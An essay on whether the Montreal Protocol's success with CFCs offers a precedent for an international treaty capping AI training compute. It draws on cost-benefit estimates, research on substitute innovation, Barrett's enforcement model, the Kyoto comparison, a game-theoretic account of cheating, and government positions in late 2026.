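Estimates of benefits so far in the future depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits. A dollar of benefit a century away counts as 14 cents today at a 2 percent rate, and as less than one cent at 5 percent. Sunstein notes that the analysts chose a fairly low rate. Even if they had overstated the benefits 65-fold, though, the United States would still have roughly broken even by cutting CFCs on its own.

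Cutting alone would have bought time without solving the problem, as the EPA's projections of ozone loss show:

| Year | No controls | United States cuts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, growth in other countries would have cancelled almost all the effect of its restraint by 2100. It therefore had a reason to act alone and a much stronger reason to get every other country to join.

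These sums affected the decision. The EPA wanted aggressive controls, but the White House budget office opposed them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers then helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also gives economic arguments a significant role. Luck may have helped too, since President Reagan, who overruled sceptics in his administration, had twice had skin cancers removed.

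European governments were less eager. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The European Community wanted a freeze and the United States wanted a 95 percent cut, and they compromised on a 50 percent cut in the 1987 treaty.

### DuPont and the substitutes

Having few companies to persuade made agreement easier. DuPont led the American market and was the largest CFC producer in the world. In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory of ozone loss was "purely speculative". But in 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze, and it later promised to stop making CFCs.

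Sunstein thinks it is still unclear why DuPont changed its position, but several reasons are plausible. CFCs were not especially profitable and had become bad for the company's image. American producers were making progress on substitutes, and a worldwide limit would create customers for them. DuPont also warned that without broad participation, CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. By 1990 ICI saw similar opportunities, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

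*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) disputes the common claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs were ready. Chemists had known for decades which molecules might replace CFCs, and factories already made two of them. But the industry did not know how to make most of them cheaply, how toxic they were, or how to adapt equipment to them. Manufacturers had begun research in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation.

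Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes for CFCs. As a comparison, she did the same for a group of hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the numbers were flat. After 1987, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals to get a closer match, gave increases of 135 and 180 percent.

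She also tested other explanations. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the treaty, but they climbed gradually. Consumer pressure doesn't explain the increase either, since patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer products.

The difference between 135 and 400 percent shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. Companies may also have been responding to the ozone hole itself, which scientists firmly linked to CFCs in March 1988. But the evidence is strong that most of the work on substitutes came after the treaty.

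The phase-out was cheap partly because the treaty made companies look for cheaper methods. In 1987 governments agreed to a cut that industry thought it could manage. The research that followed lowered the cost of further cuts, and governments tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) describes how this process reinforced itself. Once companies knew that a new alternative would lead to another phase-out, they had a reason to invent one.

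### Barrett's account of why countries joined

American self-interest does not explain why poorer countries joined. Many of them used few CFCs and had more urgent problems than skin cancer. India resisted at first because it planned to make and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The economist Scott Barrett attributes their participation to the treaty's ban on trade with outsiders and its payments to developing countries. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each country does better by leaving the effort to others, although all would be better off if everyone made it. The trade ban changes the decision about joining. A simple inequality captures the idea. A country gains by joining if

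b + p + t × s > c,

where b is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, p is the payment it receives, t is what it would lose if the whole world stopped trading the chemicals with it, s is the share of the world market already inside the treaty, and c is the cost of its cuts.

Suppose b is 4, c is 10, t is 20 and there is no payment. The country stays out at first, but it gains by joining once the members have more than 30 percent of the market. Each new member increases the pressure on the rest to join. If the country receives a payment of 6, which covers its net cost, it gains by joining as soon as it has any trade to lose.

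Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most others are doing. The payments also made the threat fair, because without them rich countries would have been forcing poor ones to pay for a problem that the rich had mostly caused.

A threat to ban trade works only if other countries believe it, and they may not, because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because members feared that CFC production would move to non-members, and a ban would prevent that. He adds that members never had to carry out the threat, and he thinks that a treaty strong enough to keep countries from leaving can also deter smaller violations. North Korea, however, ignored its HCFC limits for years, perhaps because it had so little trade to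 lose.

*Why cooperate* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) offers indirect support. It examined whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as a motive. Countries might have chosen not to free ride because staying outside had become costly, or because joining had never cost them much.

Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were unusually good. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

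### The comparison with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, and the United States refused to ratify it. Sunstein attributes the contrast with Montreal to national costs and benefits. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied. Some European governments that had resisted limits on CFCs became leading supporters of limits on greenhouse gases, so it is hard to explain the two outcomes by how much each country cares about the environment.

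Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that one cannot meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change, which has far more causes than ozone loss. This is a good objection to using cost-benefit estimates to decide whether Kyoto was worthwhile. It is a weaker objection to Sunstein's historical claim, which requires only that governments believed the estimates.

Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could reject any new limit that wasn't high enough to offset the penalty. Canada had promised to bring its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25 percent above it. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions were already far lower, so joining required no cuts.

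Sunstein's account implies that a compute treaty needs the United States and China each to expect a net gain. Barrett's account implies that the treaty must also leave states worse off if they stay out or cheat than if they comply.

### Giving up a source of power

Cost would make a compute treaty hard for states to accept, because AI training has no substitute that removes the danger and keeps the benefits. A country that trains fewer or smaller models gives up some of what those models could have done, including research, software and medicine. The EPA put the entire American cost of the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion, or roughly $60 billion in today's money. Stargate, a single data-centre programme that President Trump announced in January 2025, had a planned budget of $500 billion. Investment is not a measure of what a cap would cost, and Stargate's spending has lagged behind its plans,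 but the comparison suggests that a cap would face much more opposition than the Protocol did.

AI is also a source of military power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, reject national limits outright. They call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. Missiles are weapons that inspectors can count, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on computing, factories, energy and skilled people. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument, which they then edited.)

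Some opponents of a treaty argue that compliance would be hard to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign without any change in the equipment that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They think China would gain from slowing the United States because it is behind. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms agreements as precedents. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

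A model's many uses are a good argument against banning particular uses, but a weaker one against a training budget, which limits the computing that goes into making models, whatever people later do with them. Their alternative, export controls, also depends on counting chips and finding out who uses them. They describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking to rent restricted chips through the cloud. Such leaks weaken export controls, as they would a treaty.

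The argument about cheating is harder to answer. Inspectors could probably measure a large country's total computing fairly well, but they could easily miss a single forbidden run. A government that expected its rival to hide such runs would have little reason to give up its own.

### When breaking a cap pays

The incentive to cheat depends on how much a government fears the technology. Suppose that two rival countries have agreed to a cap, and each must decide whether to exceed it. Extra training is worth v to the country that does it. If only one country does it, that country also gains an advantage a, and its rival loses the same amount. Each country's extra training carries a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of d to both countries. The first country's results are:

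| | Rival keeps to the cap | Rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to the cap** | 0 | −a − d |
| **Exceeds the cap** | v + a − d | v − 2d |

Whatever the rival does, exceeding the cap pays if d is less than v + a. But both countries are better off keeping to the cap than both exceeding it if d is more than half of v. A treaty is therefore useful but fragile when

v ÷ 2 < d < v + a.

Suppose two countries each gain 10 from an activity, and each country's activity does the same harm to both. With no strategic advantage at stake, both would benefit from a treaty to stop, yet each would be tempted to break it, if that harm is between 5 and 10 per country. If continuing while the other stops brings a strategic advantage worth 20, the range widens to between 5 and 30. Rivalry therefore makes this situation much more likely. CFCs involved almost no such advantage, and by the EPA's figures,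 the harm to the United States was great enough to justify acting alone.

A government that feared AI enough would also hold back on its own. In the example with rivalry, it would do so if it put d above 30. Supporters of limits therefore reply that restraint need not be a sacrifice, since a country that loses control of its own AI suffers along with everyone else. That is sound, but depends on what governments believe. If one country puts d at 3 and the other at 40, the first will not want a treaty.

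A country that limited compute alone would also achieve less than one that cut CFCs alone. American cuts in CFCs would have reduced ozone loss for decades before growth elsewhere cancelled them out. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. If it had frozen its capacity then, and capacity elsewhere had kept doubling every nine months, the other countries would have matched the original world total in 18 months.

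### Concentrated industries and new inventions

Some people think the ozone problem was too easy to be a useful precedent. One commenter on a forum post by Dlal (2024) marking the treaty's anniversary called it "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that AI is also a concentrated industry, with a handful of leading laboratories.

DuPont never had as much control over CFCs as TSMC and ASML have over advanced chips and the machines that make them. Even Dodge and Hochberg agree that control of the main inputs is concentrated in Western and allied countries, though they think this may last only five to ten years.

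The concentration of chip production can discourage a treaty as well as make one easier to enforce. If the United States can deny chips to China without limiting itself, it may prefer to do that for as long as it works. Chipmakers also lack DuPont's motive for supporting a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, the companies that lost CFC sales could sell substitutes, whereas a compute cap would mainly reduce chipmakers' sales. The nearest equivalent would be a rule requiring new chips with built-in usage counters, which would give manufacturers a replacement to sell.

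Dugoua's findings support a more hopeful reply. Companies developed CFC substitutes partly because limits were coming, so the lack of a safe alternative to large training runs today does not prove that nobody could invent one. But inventors respond to whatever a treaty makes scarce. Limits on CFCs rewarded chemists who found other molecules, whereas limits on compute would reward researchers who got more capability out of each operation, which would weaken the cap. To encourage safer AI, a treaty would have to reward safety itself, such as by granting a larger allowance for training methods that pass agreed tests.

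### Washington, Beijing and Brussels in late 2026

The American government opposed strict regulation, although it had become less dismissive of the risks. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

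China's government was more open to international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write rules that favour China. In November 2026 the country's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If China's leaders share that fear, they have their own reason for restraint, though the essay doesn't amount to an offer to limit China's computing.

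The European Union wanted more computing power. Xinhua reported in November that the European Commission planned seven very large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. According to EUbusiness, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. All countries other than the United States and China together had less than that in March 2025, so a quota based on past shares would rule out a 15 percent share for Europe.

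None of these governments was proposing a national limit on training compute.

### Agreeing to a quota and making it work

Whether governments would agree to quotas is a separate question from whether quotas would work. A serious AI accident might frighten the United States and China into signing a treaty, but hidden chips would still be just as hard to find. Even if better inspections made a quota enforceable, a government that expects to win the AI race might still refuse to sign.

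In the example with rivalry, suppose that d is 15. Both countries would gain from a treaty, but either could gain 15 by breaking it while the other obeyed. If the penalty for cheating were 20, inspectors would need more than a 75 percent chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If the penalty were only 10, even certain detection would not deter it.

Governments can also make agreement easier by setting limits that require no immediate change, like Russia's under Kyoto. A compute treaty might begin by capping each country at four times its present capacity. Governments could then declare their chips and test inspections before the cap began to constrain them. The ozone treaty also started modestly, but its first limit was a freeze at 1986 levels, and each round of research made the next cut cheaper.

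Delay would be more harmful with compute than it was under the Montreal Protocol. A country whose capacity doubled every nine months would quadruple it in 18 months and reach the cap. If researchers also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the country's hardware could then do work that would have taken about 21 times its capacity at the start.
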